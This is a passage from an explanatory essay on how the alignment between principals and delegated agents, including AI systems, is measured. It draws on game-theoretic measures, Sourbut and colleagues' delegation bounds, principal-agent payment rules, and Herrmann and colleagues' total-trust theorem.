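| 1,000 | 0.99 | 99.7% |

Sourbut and colleagues prove that both CA and the loss approach 1 as the number of possible claims grows. CA is high because the travellers agree about almost every large change, such as moving from both claiming 2 to both claiming 100. But neither can make that change alone, whereas each can undercut the other by a dollar and always gains by doing so. The selfishness level captures this incentive. It stays at 0.5 for all three versions of the game because it depends only on the bonus, as Apt and Schäfer show.

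Real players often avoid the loss. Scientific American describes an experiment in which 51 members of the Game Theory Society played the original version. Of the 45 who chose a single number, three claimed 2 and 33 claimed 95 or more. In another experiment, C. Monica Capra and colleagues had students claim between 80 and 200 cents. The average claim was 180 cents when the bonus and penalty were 5 cents (CA about 0.83), and 120 cents when they were 80 cents (CA about 0.06). The Nash equilibrium is 80 cents in both cases. Higher collective alignment went with better results for these students, even though it does not change what perfectly rational players would do.

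Language models seem to behave more like the perfectly rational players. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models released in 2024 and 2025 to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5. All except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. But CA is low in that small version, so the result does not show that the models would undercut each other all the way down from 100.

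### Best totals and individual maxima

Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner proposed a simpler measure in 2021. It comes from two inequalities that hold in every game:

actual total ≤ best possible total ≤ sum of the players' individual maxima

The coordination inequality compares what the players achieve together with the best they could achieve. The alignment inequality compares that best with an ideal in which every player gets their favourite outcome at once. The corresponding measure of alignment is the best possible total payoff minus the sum of the players' individual maximum payoffs, so it is never above 0.

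The measure is the players' best possible total minus the sum of their individual best payoffs. The two cars' best total is 8 and each car's best payoff is 6, so their measure is 8 − 12 = −4. The passengers' best total is 10 and their individual best payoffs are 4 and 6, so their measure is 0. The measure reaches its maximum of 0 whenever all players share a best outcome, as the passengers do with BA, even if they disagree about everything else. The passengers' CA is only 0.63 because the first likes AA least and the second likes BB least.

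Changing the unit of one player's utility can change this measure too. For example, halving the second car's payoffs raises the measure from −4 to −2. Unlike CA, it also changes if we rescale everyone's payoffs together, so doubling both cars' payoffs gives −8. A value of −4 therefore means little unless we know how large the payoffs are.

The measure and CA are nevertheless related. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the sum of individual maxima exceeds the best possible total by at most

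K·(m₁ + … + mₙ)·(1 − CA)

where K is again the constant that turns a distance into a limit on the gap at any single outcome. It is 1 for the largest-entry norm, so the limit for the two cars is 6 × 2/3 = 4, which is exactly the gap between 8 and 12.

Agents can lose a lot by failing to coordinate even when the gap is small. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.99 and 0.01, the best total is 1.98 and the individual maxima sum to 2, so the measure is −0.02. But the agents' actual total is 0.02, which is 1.96 below the best. By this measure the agents are almost perfectly aligned, and nearly all of the loss counts as a failure to coordinate.

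### Common and competitive parts

Another approach separates what two players share from what they compete over. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split each pair of payoffs into their average, which both players get, and half their difference, which one player gains and the other loses. The split for the two cars is:

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
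| Common part, for each car | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Competitive part, first car | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Competitive part, second car | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In the common part, the cars have the same payoffs, and the best they can do is 4 each. The competitive part is a zero-sum game in which route A is always the better choice, so both take it and get 0. Adding the two results gives each car 4, which Kalai and Kalai call the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. The cars could achieve it by taking different routes, with the car on the autobahn paying 2 to the car on the beachfront.

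The largest entry of the competitive part is 2, and each car's utility function has size 3. The ratio, 2/3, equals 1 − CA. This holds for any two players whose utility functions have equal size after we subtract their centres.

The coco value can also favour one player. In Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. They would earn $680 in total if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport. The common part splits this total equally, giving each vendor $340. In the competitive part, both choose the beach, which is worth $100 to the first vendor and −$100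 to the second. The coco value is therefore $440 for the first and $240 for the second, which they can reach if the first goes to the beach, the second goes to the airport, and the first pays the second $160.

This works only if the players can make binding agreements and payments, and measure utility in the same unit, such as money. The value also relies on a solution for zero-sum games that covers only two players. The cars meet these conditions only if they can pay each other in something they value equally.

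### Calibration

Suppose that agents overcome all these difficulties and always maximize their own total utility. If each agent also has exactly its principal's preferences, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one of them without being worse for another. It does not necessarily maximize the principals' total utility, because an agent and its principal can have the same preferences but measure utility in different units.

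| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | 3, 6 | 6, 4 | 2, 12 | 0, 0 |
| Agents | 6, 3 | 12, 2 | 4, 6 | 0, 0 |

The first agent's numbers are double its principal's, and the second's are half. Both pairs have an IA of 1. The agents choose AB because it gives them their highest total, 14. The principals' total is 10 at AB, but would have been 14 at BA. The agents cooperated perfectly, but maximizing their own total gave the first principal's interests four times the weight of the second's, instead of equal weight.

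Sourbut and colleagues describe this rate with calibration ratios, rᵢ = m̂ᵢ/mᵢ, which divide the size of each principal's utility function by the size of its agent's. The ratios here are 1/2 and 2. If all the ratios are equal, fully aligned and cooperative agents also achieve the principals' highest total. In the original two-car game, the ratios are 1/3 for the first pair and 1 for the second. (The paper's worked example lists them the other way round.)

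IA can't detect poor calibration, because it ignores units. Somebody must decide how much one principal's gain counts against another's loss. Sourbut and colleagues add that software agents may have no welfare in the ordinary sense. In that case, the weights in the agents' total describe the trade-offs they make when they cooperate. Those trade-offs might come from the agents' instructions or from exchange rates between goods, and they need not be fair.

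### A limit on the principals' losses

Theorem 1 of Sourbut and colleagues combines these sources of loss into one limit. It measures welfare as average utility, so the principals' loss is their highest possible average minus the average they actually get. The theorem says that this loss is at most

(4K/n)·Σ m̂ᵢ·(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*·[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)·(w\* − w₀)] + R

The first term applies the limit for a single agent and principal to each pair and averages the results. A pair with poor alignment contributes more if its principal's utility function is large.

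The bracket measures how far the agents fall short of w\*, their own highest possible average. Let w₀ be the lowest average in any Nash equilibrium, and let w_ε be the lowest average when agents choose only as well as their individual capabilities require. The difference w₀ − w_ε is how much individual mistakes can lower this worst-case average. It can be large even if the mistakes are small, because in some games tiny errors by each agent can take the group from the best possible average to almost the worst.

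Collective capability (CC) measures how well the agents work together. A CC of 0 guarantees them only w_ε, and a CC of 1 guarantees them w_ε plus the whole gap between w₀ and w\*. The agents might achieve this improvement through communication, commitments or shared norms. Multiplying the agents' loss by r\*, a number between the smallest and largest calibration ratios, converts it into the principals' units.

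R accounts for the remaining differences in calibration. It can be set to 0 if all the ratios are equal, or if the agents' CA is 1, because the agents then have no conflicts to resolve at the wrong rate.

We can apply the theorem to the two cars on route A, using the largest-entry norm and r\* = 2/3:

| Source of loss | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Individual misalignment | 2 × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6) | 2.33 |
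| Individual mistakes | 2/3 × (3 − 3) | 0 |
| Failure to cooperate | 2/3 × (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) | 0.67 |
| Poor calibration | R | 0.67 |
| Limit on the average loss | | 3.67 |

The passengers get an average of 2.5 instead of 5, so their loss is 2.5. Their loss could never exceed 3.5, even with both cars on the beachfront, so the limit is correct but excludes no possible loss. The limit is much more useful in the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section. There, alignment is perfect, the agents make no mistakes, and all the ratios are 1, so only the cooperation term remains. That term gives a limit of 0.98, exactly what each principal loses.

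Agents in such games also have the most to gain from improving that term. Tewolde and colleagues measured average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates, which is in effect an estimate of CC. Without help, the models averaged 0.07. They averaged 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner, 0.70 when they could hand their decisions to a mediator, and 0.80 when they could agree on payments that depended on their actions. Information about a new partner's past behaviour helped much less, with averages of 0.23 to 0.32. In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these arrangements, but so can universal defection. How well agents cooperate therefore depends on both the agents and the institutions they act within.

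### Simulated delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues tested their bounds on random games with about ten outcomes. They varied one of the four measures from 0 to 1 and held the other three at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 games, found the combinations of pure strategies that fitted the chosen capabilities, and averaged the principals' welfare over those combinations.

Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Low CA limited the principals' welfare even when conditions were otherwise good, because no available outcome suited them all. The same relationships appeared in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1, although the limits were looser when the fixed measures were low.

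In 100,000 games simulated to study calibration, principals could lose welfare when the ratios were unequal, even if every agent was perfectly aligned and the agents achieved their highest total.

These simulations support the claim that all four measures matter on average, but they select the agents' strategies using the theorem's definitions of capability, so they do not test whether real agents behave this way. Random payoffs are also unlikely to produce the long chain of small incentives to deviate found in the traveller's dilemma, where players can lose almost everything even when CA is 0.99.

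## Payment rules that give agent and principal the same preferences

The measures so far describe an agent whose preferences are fixed. A principal who pays the agent can change what the agent wants by changing what it pays for. Suppose the agent chooses a project with an uncertain monetary payoff w. A payment rule f gives the agent f(w) and leaves the principal w − f(w). Both care only about money and are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. If one is more risk-averse than the other, they may disagree about which projects to take.

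In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), the economist Robert Wilson studied the more general case of a syndicate, a group whose members make a common decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. He asked when a single utility function can represent the whole group, partly to understand how investors might delegate decisions to professional managers. Ross applied Wilson's approach to one principal and one agent in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973).

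### The similarity condition

Let U be the principal's utility function for money and G the agent's. Ross's similarity condition, which he credits to Wilson, is that for every payoff w,

U(w − f(w)) = a·G(f(w)) + b

for some positive number a and some constant b. The principal's utility is then a positive affine transformation of the agent's, so both rank all gambles over w the same way. Their IA is 1 for any list of payoffs. They still have opposite interests when they negotiate the fee, since every dollar the agent receives is one the principal loses.

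The condition is easiest to meet with exponential utility, −e^(−x/T), where T is the person's risk tolerance. Someone with a tolerance of 300 would be indifferent between refusing and taking a bet with an even chance of winning 300 or losing about 147, however rich they are.

Suppose the principal has a tolerance of 300 and the agent has a tolerance of 100. The agent gets a share s of the payoff plus a salary k. Their utilities are

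agent: −e^(−(s·w + k)/100) = e^(−k/100) · [−e^(−w/(100/s))]

principal: −e^(−((1 − s)·w − k)/300) = e^(k/300) · [−e^(−w/(300/(1 − s)))]

The salary only multiplies each utility function by a positive number, so it doesn't affect how the agent or the principal ranks gambles, but the share does. An agent that bears a fraction s of a gamble judges the whole gamble as if its risk tolerance were 100/s, and the principal, bearing the rest, judges it as if its own were 300/(1 − s). These are equal when s is 1/4. Both are then 400, the sum of the original tolerances of 100 and 300.

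Consider a project with an even chance of gaining 200 or losing 140. The table shows the certain sum that the agent and the principal would each consider just as good as their share of it.

| Agent's share | Value to agent | Value to principal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | −1.3 | −3.8 | Both refuse |
| One half | −17.5 | 3.1 | Principal wants it, agent refuses |

If the agent has a quarter share, both agent and principal would accept the project when the chance of gaining 200 is above about 52%. If the agent has a half share, the principal would accept it above 48% but the agent only above 62%, so the larger stake makes the agent too cautious for the principal. Their IA is still 0.92 when calculated with the mean and root mean square over a gain of 200, no change and a loss of 140.

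The quarter share also lets them take risks that neither would take alone. If the possible loss is 130 instead of 140, the principal and the agent would each refuse to bear the whole gamble, but both accept when they share it.

### When agreement and efficient sharing go together

Similarity alone is easy to achieve, but the resulting rule may divide the risk badly. Raising the agent's pay lowers the principal's utility and raises the agent's, so for suitable a and b there is usually one fee at each payoff that makes the two sides of the equation equal. Suppose a risk-neutral principal, who cares only about the average amount received, hires an agent with exponential utility. A rule that satisfies the condition caps what the principal can receive and gives the agent almost all of any large gain. The principal then agrees with the agent because the cap makes the principal cautious too. Both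 could do better if the principal took all the risk and paid a fixed wage.

Risk sharing is efficient if the payment rule is Pareto-optimal for the two of them. This requires

U′(w − f(w)) = λ·G′(f(w))

for every w, where U′ and G′ are the values of an extra dollar to each and λ is a positive constant that depends on how they settle the terms. If the ratio of U′ to G′ differed between two payoffs, both could gain by moving money towards the agent in one case and towards the principal in the other.

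Ross found that any two of similarity, efficiency and linearity imply the third. A linear rule pays a constant share plus a fixed sum. To see why the first two imply linearity, let f′ be the part of an extra dollar of payoff that goes to the agent. Differentiating the similarity condition gives

U′·(1 − f′) = a·G′·f′

Substituting λ·G′ for U′ and cancelling G′ gives f′ = λ/(λ + a), which is the same at every payoff. The other two implications follow from the same equations if each party bears some of the risk. This condition excludes the fixed wage, which is linear and efficient when the principal is risk-neutral but leaves the agent indifferent between all projects, with an IA of 0.5.

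Whether all three can hold depends on each party's risk tolerance, −U′/U″, which may change with wealth. Efficient sharing gives the agent a share of each extra dollar equal to its share of their combined risk tolerance at that point. The rule is linear only if this share stays constant. Ross showed that it does so over a range of λ only if both risk tolerances are linear in wealth with the same slope, which is 0 for exponential utility.

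With logarithmic utility, risk tolerance equals wealth, so its slope is 1. If the principal has 300 and the agent has 100, giving the agent a quarter of w gives both of them the utility function ln(400 + w), apart from a constant. Here a salary does change the share the agent needs. If the principal first pays the agent 60, the principal has 240 and the agent has 160, so the agent's share must rise to 40%.

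The words "over a range of values of λ" are necessary because two equally rich people with the same utility function, whatever its shape, can satisfy all three conditions by splitting every payoff equally. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, prove that such exceptions occur only at isolated values of λ. If one of these two people negotiated slightly better terms, a linear rule would generally no longer be efficient.

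Pratt and Zeckhauser ask whether three oil companies that want to buy a lease together must agree on how to divide costs and revenues before they decide whether to buy. If their risk tolerances are linear with the same slope, they can decide first, because the ranking of projects doesn't depend on the division. In any other group the ranking can depend on the division, and the group may even accept a coin toss between two projects when it would reject either one on its own. Pratt and Zeckhauser compare this to a couple choosing between tennis in the Bahamas and shopping in Paris. Each would rather stay at home than take the other's holiday, but both may prefer tossing a coin to staying at home. A principal and agent whose ranking depends on the division must settle how to share the payoff before they can rank projects together.

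Jensen's *How suboptimal are linear sharing rules* finds that when investors have to join a common investment pool with a linear sharing rule, those with low risk aversion can suffer severe losses or impose them on others.

For some choices, the agent and principal don't need matching preferences. Ross points out that if one option pays the most whatever happens, people will choose it regardless of their attitudes to risk. Any fee that rises with the payoff is then enough to make the agent choose the option the principal prefers.

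These results assume that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. When beliefs differ, Pratt and Zeckhauser show that equal slopes are not enough and every member needs a constant tolerance to avoid the problems above. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, show that people with different beliefs act like a single rational decision-maker if they share payoffs linearly in each state of the world, but that linear sharing is not necessary. This corrects Wilson's earlier claim that it was. Their counterexample has three members, so it does not apply to one principal and one agent.

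### Effort that only the agent bears

Harris and Raviv (1979) point out in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* that in Wilson's and Ross's models, the agent's action affects the agent only through the payoff, so the two parties can disagree only because of their attitudes to risk. But most agents would also prefer to work less, while the principal doesn't mind how hard they work.

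Suppose the agent with a quarter share could add 100 to the payoff by doing extra work that it would pay 40 to avoid. The agent would earn only 25 from the work, so it declines, although the principal would gain 75. The agent and principal rank all gambles over money the same way but still disagree about whether the agent should do the work. The problem is worse if the principal can bear much more risk than the agent. If the principal's risk tolerance is 9,900 and the agent's is 100, the agent's matching share is only 1%, and it would earn 1 from the same work.

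A share above 40% would make the work worthwhile for the agent, but it would also make the agent refuse the gamble of +200 or −130 that both agent and principal accept when the agent's share is a quarter. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) describe this tension in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, noting that pay has to allocate risk as well as reward work, and that stronger incentives often force a risk-averse agent to bear unwanted risk.

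If the principal could observe the work, it could require that work as a condition of payment and keep the quarter share, with a salary to cover the agent's cost. Harris and Raviv prove that when the agent is risk-averse and its effort affects the payoff in an uncertain way, both parties can do better with a contract that depends on effort than with one that depends only on the payoff. Even with an imperfect signal of effort, they can improve any smooth contract by adding a threshold, under some assumptions about the signal's errors. If the signal is above the threshold, the principal pays the agent according to a schedule. If it is below, the agent gets a lower fixed sum, as when an employer dismisses a worker.

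Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, explains what the best contract looks like when the principal sees only the payoff. In the simplest case, the principal is risk-neutral and the agent either works hard or doesn't. Let H(w) and L(w) be the probability densities of payoff w with and without hard work. The best payment rule satisfies

1/G′(f(w)) = c₁ + c₂·[1 − L(w)/H(w)]

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Since an extra dollar is worth less to a richer agent, the left side rises with pay. The agent therefore earns more when the payoff is stronger evidence of hard work.

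A higher payoff can be weaker evidence that the agent worked hard. Suppose payoffs cluster around one figure in bad markets and a higher one in good markets, and hard work raises both figures slightly. A payoff just above the lower figure then suggests hard work, while a larger payoff just below the higher figure suggests the opposite. The best rule for motivating the agent pays less for the larger payoff, so the agent prefers the smaller one.

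Such a rule could be harmful if the agent also chose the projects. In Holmström's example, removing the effect of oil prices from an oil executive's pay would make it a better measure of effort, but could distort the executive's investment decisions. The economist Peter Diamond studied managers who make choices as well as exert effort, and argued that the choices are often much more important. In a simple model with three states of nature, the best payment rule approaches a linear share as the cost of effort shrinks relative to the payoffs.

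### Results that pay cannot depend on

The similarity condition also assumes that w includes everything the principal cares about. Suppose the principal values its reputation, but no contract can measure it. Any payment rule then pays the agent the same for two projects that earn the same amount, so the agent is indifferent between them even if one would ruin the principal's reputation.

Stronger incentives can make this worse by giving the agent a reason to sacrifice what the contract leaves out. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where powerful but misaligned incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts to increase their bonuses. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of teachers' bonuses tied to test results, which draw effort away from work that is harder to measure. A school may do better to pay a fixed salary. It could also split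 the job between a teacher who concentrates on mathematics scores and earns a bonus, and another who does the rest for a salary.

A salary removes a reason for the teacher to act against the school's preferences, but it doesn't give the teacher those preferences, so the school has to rely on the teacher's other reasons for doing the job well.

### Selling the project to the agent

Hidden effort causes no loss if the agent is risk-neutral, because the principal can sell it the whole payoff for a fixed price. Suppose a project earns 1,000 on average, or 1,100 if the agent does extra work that costs it 40, and the agent could earn 200 elsewhere. At a price of 860, an agent that does the work expects 1,100 − 860 − 40 = 200, so it is just willing to buy. It then does the work because it receives the full 100 that the work adds, which exceeds the cost of 40. Harris and Raviv prove that no contract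 can improve on such a sale for both parties, even one that depends directly on the agent's effort.

The sale does not satisfy the similarity condition. The principal gets 860 whatever happens, so only the agent cares about the project's payoff. Their IA is 0.5, yet the principal loses nothing by leaving every decision to the agent. If the principal also cared about its reputation, the sale would not protect that reputation.

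A risk-averse agent that buys the project gives up the benefits of sharing risk. The agent with a risk tolerance of 100 would need to be paid about 64 to take on the whole gamble of +200 or −130, even though the gamble gains 35 on average. It would accept a quarter share of the same gamble without any payment.

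## How much alignment delegation requires

When no payment rule gives the agent its principal's preferences, the principal must decide whether to delegate to an imperfectly aligned agent. A biased agent may be the better choice if the principal would otherwise decide with less information. Economists have studied this trade-off with simpler measures of alignment than IA.

### The distance between ideal decisions

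*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision affects both. The simplest version of the model measures their disagreement by a single number, the distance b between their ideal decisions.

Suppose a city council must set a budget for repairing a bridge. The right amount, θ million, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million, and the council's loss from spending y million is (y − θ)². Its engineer knows θ but always wants to spend b million more. Without the engineer, the council does best to spend 0.5 million, and its average loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the council delegates, the engineer spends θ + b million and the loss is always b². Delegating is therefore better when b is below √(1/12), or about 0.29.

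This limit depends on how much the council already knows. If it knew that θ was between 0.45 and 0.55, its average loss from deciding alone would be a hundred times smaller, and b would have to be below 0.029. To convert both limits to IA scores, we use the mean and root mean square and give equal weight to every combination of a possible θ and a budget from 0 to 1. The council needs an engineer who scores at least 0.58 under the original limit and 0.89 under the stricter one.

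The council could also ask for advice and keep the decision. Crawford and Sobel show that the adviser then reveals only which of several intervals θ lies in. If b is 0.1, the engineer will reveal at most whether θ is above or below 0.3. The council then spends the midpoint of that interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the engineer wants to spend 0.4, which is halfway between the two budgets, so 0.3 is the only cutoff at which the engineer has no reason to lie. The council's average loss is 0.031 with this advice, compared with 0.083 without it and 0.01 if the engineer decides.

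*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) proves more generally that a principal prefers to delegate rather than ask for advice unless the conflict is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the bridge example, advice contains information only if b is below 0.25, and delegating is better whenever it does.

With a spending limit, the council can benefit from delegating even to a more biased engineer. If b is 0.3, the council's loss from full delegation is 0.09, slightly more than from deciding alone. If the council lets the engineer choose any budget up to 0.7, the average loss falls to 0.054. With the best limit, 1 − b, delegating beats deciding alone for any b below 0.5. By contrast, Dessein finds that keeping a right to veto the agent's decision typically makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

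### The chance of wanting the same project

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, use a different measure for choices between separate projects. In a special case of their model, only two of the available projects are worth considering. One of the two is worth B to the principal, one of the two is worth something to the agent, and the congruence parameter α is the probability that these are the same project. At first, neither party can tell the projects apart. Each can then do research, which reveals either all the payoffs or nothing.

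Suppose B is 100, α is 0.8, and research succeeds with probability 0.3 for the principal and 0.4 for the agent. A principal who keeps the right to decide picks its own favourite project if its research succeeds and otherwise follows the agent's suggestion. Its expected payoff, before the cost of research, is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 80 = 52.4. If it gives the agent the right to decide, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 50. The difference of 2.4 comes entirely from cases in which both are informed and want different projects.

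Delegation can still be worthwhile, because an agent that nobody can overrule has more reason to do research. If the principal's own research is unchanged, delegation is worthwhile here if it raises the agent's chance of success from 40% to 45%. But the agent's benefit from being informed rises by only about 9%, so its effort would have to respond strongly. Aghion and Tirole point out that the principal should keep the decision if its own chance of being informed is at least α, because after delegating it would do better with an uninformed agent that had to ask for its advice.

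Congruence and b each describe a single kind of decision, and the principal must know both. Herrmann and colleagues consider this unrealistic for AI systems, so they let the principal be uncertain about both the agent's beliefs and its values. They ask what the principal would have to believe about the agent to let it make every possible decision.

### Total trust

Suppose first that the agent has the same utility function as the principal and only their beliefs may differ. Herrmann and colleagues say that the principal values the agent if, in every decision problem, it expects at least as much from letting the agent choose as from any option it could pick itself. They take the exact condition for this, called total trust, from Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

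E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

where E is the principal's expectation. If the principal learns that the agent expects a project to earn at least 50, for example, the principal must also expect it to earn at least 50.

Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal values an agent if and only if the principal totally trusts the agent. An example shows why valuing the agent requires total trust. Suppose the principal expects a project to earn only 40 in the cases where the agent's estimate is 50 or more, and the agent's estimate is below 45 in all other cases. Given a choice between the project and a guaranteed 45, the agent will take the project only in the cases where the principal expects it to earn 40, so the principal would do better to take the guaranteed 45 every time.

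Total trust is one-sided, so the principal need not adopt the agent's estimate and can expect a project to earn 60 when the agent expects 50. But the condition must hold for every quantity the two might bet on, including ones the agent knows little about, and few people would trust a weather forecaster this much about investments.

### When values may differ as well

Herrmann and colleagues' main theorem covers agents whose values may also differ from the principal's. An act is an option whose consequences may depend on the state of the world. Under assumptions discussed below, the principal values the agent if and only if the agent prefers act A to act B whenever the principal would prefer A to B after learning the agent's exact beliefs and utilities, whatever they turn out to be. So if the principal values the agent and learns that the agent considers one event more likely than another,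 the principal must consider it at least as likely.

Identical utility functions are not enough for delegation, because an agent with an IA of 1 may have beliefs that the principal would still reject after learning what they are.

A perfect IA score isn't always necessary either, although Herrmann and colleagues describe their condition as near-perfect alignment. If the agent always knows the true state, it knows what each act will lead to, so the agent and principal only need to rank the results in the same order. A principal that assigns utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 to good, middling and bad reports could then delegate every choice to an agent that assigns 1, 0.1 and 0, even though their IA score is 0.58.

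### Bets on rain

The theorem covers every possible decision, and a principal who delegates only some of them can accept more disagreement with the agent. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal thinks rain has a probability of 0.5, and someone will offer the principal a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The agent has the same utilities as the principal, and its probability of rain is either 0.6 or 0.4. The principal considers the agent far too cautious, so it would be certain of rain if it learned that the agent's probability was 0.6, and certain of a dry day if it learned that the probability was 0.4.

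The agent buys the ticket when its probability of rain is above the price. It always buys at prices below 0.4 and never buys at prices above 0.6, and the principal would do the same. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it buys only on days when the principal is sure it will rain. At a price of 0.5, the principal expects 0.25 from delegating and nothing from deciding alone. Delegating is no worse at any price, so the principal can hand over all such bets.

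The agent and principal still disagree in the way the theorem rules out. If the ticket costs 0.9 and the agent's probability is 0.6, the agent refuses to buy it, but a principal who knew that probability would buy it and make a guaranteed profit of 0.1. This disagreement does no harm as long as the principal doesn't know the agent's probability when deciding.

The principal would do even better if it could ask the agent for its probability and then decide for itself. The essay *Local Trust* makes the same point with a forecaster called Alice. If Alice says the chance of rain is 75%, you conclude that it is 70%. You would rather let her choose your bets on rain than choose them without her forecast, but you would do best to hear the forecast, adjust it and choose the bets yourself. This depends on an honest report, which Alice would give because she shares your goals in these bets. The engineer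 in the bridge example would exaggerate.

Dorst and colleagues call this kind of trust local, because it covers only decisions whose payoffs depend on the answer to a particular question. They think most real deference is local.

### How strong the theorem's assumptions are

The theorem assumes that both parties maximise expected utility and that four other conditions hold. The most demanding condition, richness, requires that any two acts can be combined into a third that follows one of them if some event occurs and the other if it does not. The event may concern the agent's own beliefs or values.

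Under richness, the disagreement about rain is no longer harmless. Suppose the ticket still costs 0.9, but the sale is valid only if the agent's probability of rain is 0.6. The principal can accept without knowing that probability, because half the time the sale is void and otherwise it makes a profit of 0.1. The agent would refuse, so the principal should not delegate. The proof of the theorem uses the same construction to show that if any disagreement would remain after the principal learned the agent's beliefs and values, there is a decision the principal should not delegate.

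Few ordinary decisions have payoffs that depend on what the agent thinks. The closest examples are decisions about the agent itself, such as whether to promote it, where its values affect the result. For most other work, the theorem is a weak argument against broad delegation. A principal could let an agent handle everything involving the weather, the accounts and the repairs without facing the kind of bet the proof relies on.

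The second condition, clarity, requires the agent to be certain of its own beliefs and values. An example from the first section shows why this matters. The agent there assigned probability 0.8 to state a when a was true, and 0.9 to state b when b was true. A principal who thinks the states equally likely totally trusts this agent, and so can delegate every decision to it. Yet if the principal learned that the agent's probability of a was 0.8, the principal would be certain of a and would pay 0.9 for a ticket worth 1 if a is true, while the agent would refuse.

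The theorem would rule out this combination, but it does not apply because the agent is unsure of its own beliefs. It assigns probability 0.2 to state b, where its beliefs would be different. If the sale were valid only when the agent had its present beliefs, the agent would expect its money back in state b and would accept. With clarity, it would ignore that possibility and refuse. Dorst and colleagues note that if an expert is certain of its own beliefs, a principal who values it on every question must adopt exactly its probabilities on learning them. Human experts are rarely that certain of their own beliefs, and total trust is the better test for those who share the principal's goals.

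Under the third condition, stochastic choice, an agent that is indifferent between two acts might choose either. This excludes employees on a fixed salary who don't care which project they work on but always choose the one their employer prefers. Their IA is 0.5, but they might still be safe to trust with everything. The last condition requires two acts with guaranteed consequences, one better for the principal than the other. This is easy to accept, since a larger and a smaller sum of money would satisfy it.

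Herrmann and colleagues admit that real agents, especially neural networks, rarely maximise expected utility. They argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify for transparent, rational agents, it must be harder for opaque ones. That is plausible, but the theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility, so it does not prove this claim.

### A biased agent with better information

When the principal knows roughly which decisions will come up, it can compare expected payoffs directly. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can leave a box closed and get 0, or open it and get −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 2. Before deciding for her, Bob learns one of the values that is not in the box.

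Bob's utility is Alice's payoff plus a constant, which is equally likely to be 4 or −3. In Herrmann and colleagues' calculations, the constant applies only when Bob opens the box, and leaving it closed is worth 0 to him. He therefore either enjoys opening boxes or dislikes it, whereas a constant added to every outcome would not change his preferences. The table shows how the constant affects his decisions.

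| Bob's extra utility from opening | When Bob opens the box | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unless he learns that it does not contain 8 | 2.33 |
| 4 | Always | 2.00 |
| −3 | Only if he learns that it does not contain −5 | 1.83 |

If the two constants are equally likely, Alice expects a payoff of 23/12, or about 1.92, from delegating to Bob. His information would raise her expected payoff by 0.33 if he shared her preferences, but his bias lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself. His IA with her, calculated from the mean and root mean square over the four possible results, is 0.84 or 0.86, depending on the constant. The council could delegate to an engineer with a score of 0.58 because the engineer's information was worth much more.

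Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a much wider margin. They score each decision-maker as losses from errors minus gains from correct decisions, so a lower score is better, and they give Bob −0.92 and Alice −2. However, they omit two of the 12 cases they list when they total Bob's gains. The mistake is also in the 2026 proceedings version. Including both cases changes his score to −1.83.

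In a second example, a correction reverses the verdict. The box is equally likely to contain −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, so Alice would leave it closed. Bob again learns one value that is not in the box, but his utility is the square root of any gain and minus the square root of any loss, so a loss of 400 matters less to him, relative to the possible gains, than to Alice. If he learns that the box does not contain 25, he opens it, although the average of the other three values is −25.

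Alice still expects about $23 from Bob's decisions, compared with $29 if he shared her preferences and nothing if she decided alone. Delegating to him is worthwhile if he charges less than $23, but his fee is $50. Even if he charged it only when he opened the box, Alice would lose about $2 on average. Herrmann and colleagues recommend delegating, but the score they give for Bob in the main text matches his results without the fee.

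### Agents that can reach other opportunities

An agent may also be able to do things the principal cannot. Herrmann and colleagues call the set of problems an agent can access its reach. For example, a well-connected broker hears of deals that never come to the client, and an AI system may negotiate at a speed or scale that no person could. The principal must then compare its results on its own set of problems with the agent's results on a different set.

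In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and utilities, and each encounters one box at random. Three boxes are available to both of them, and two more are available only to Bob.

| Possible contents | Average | Available to | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both | Open |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both | Open |
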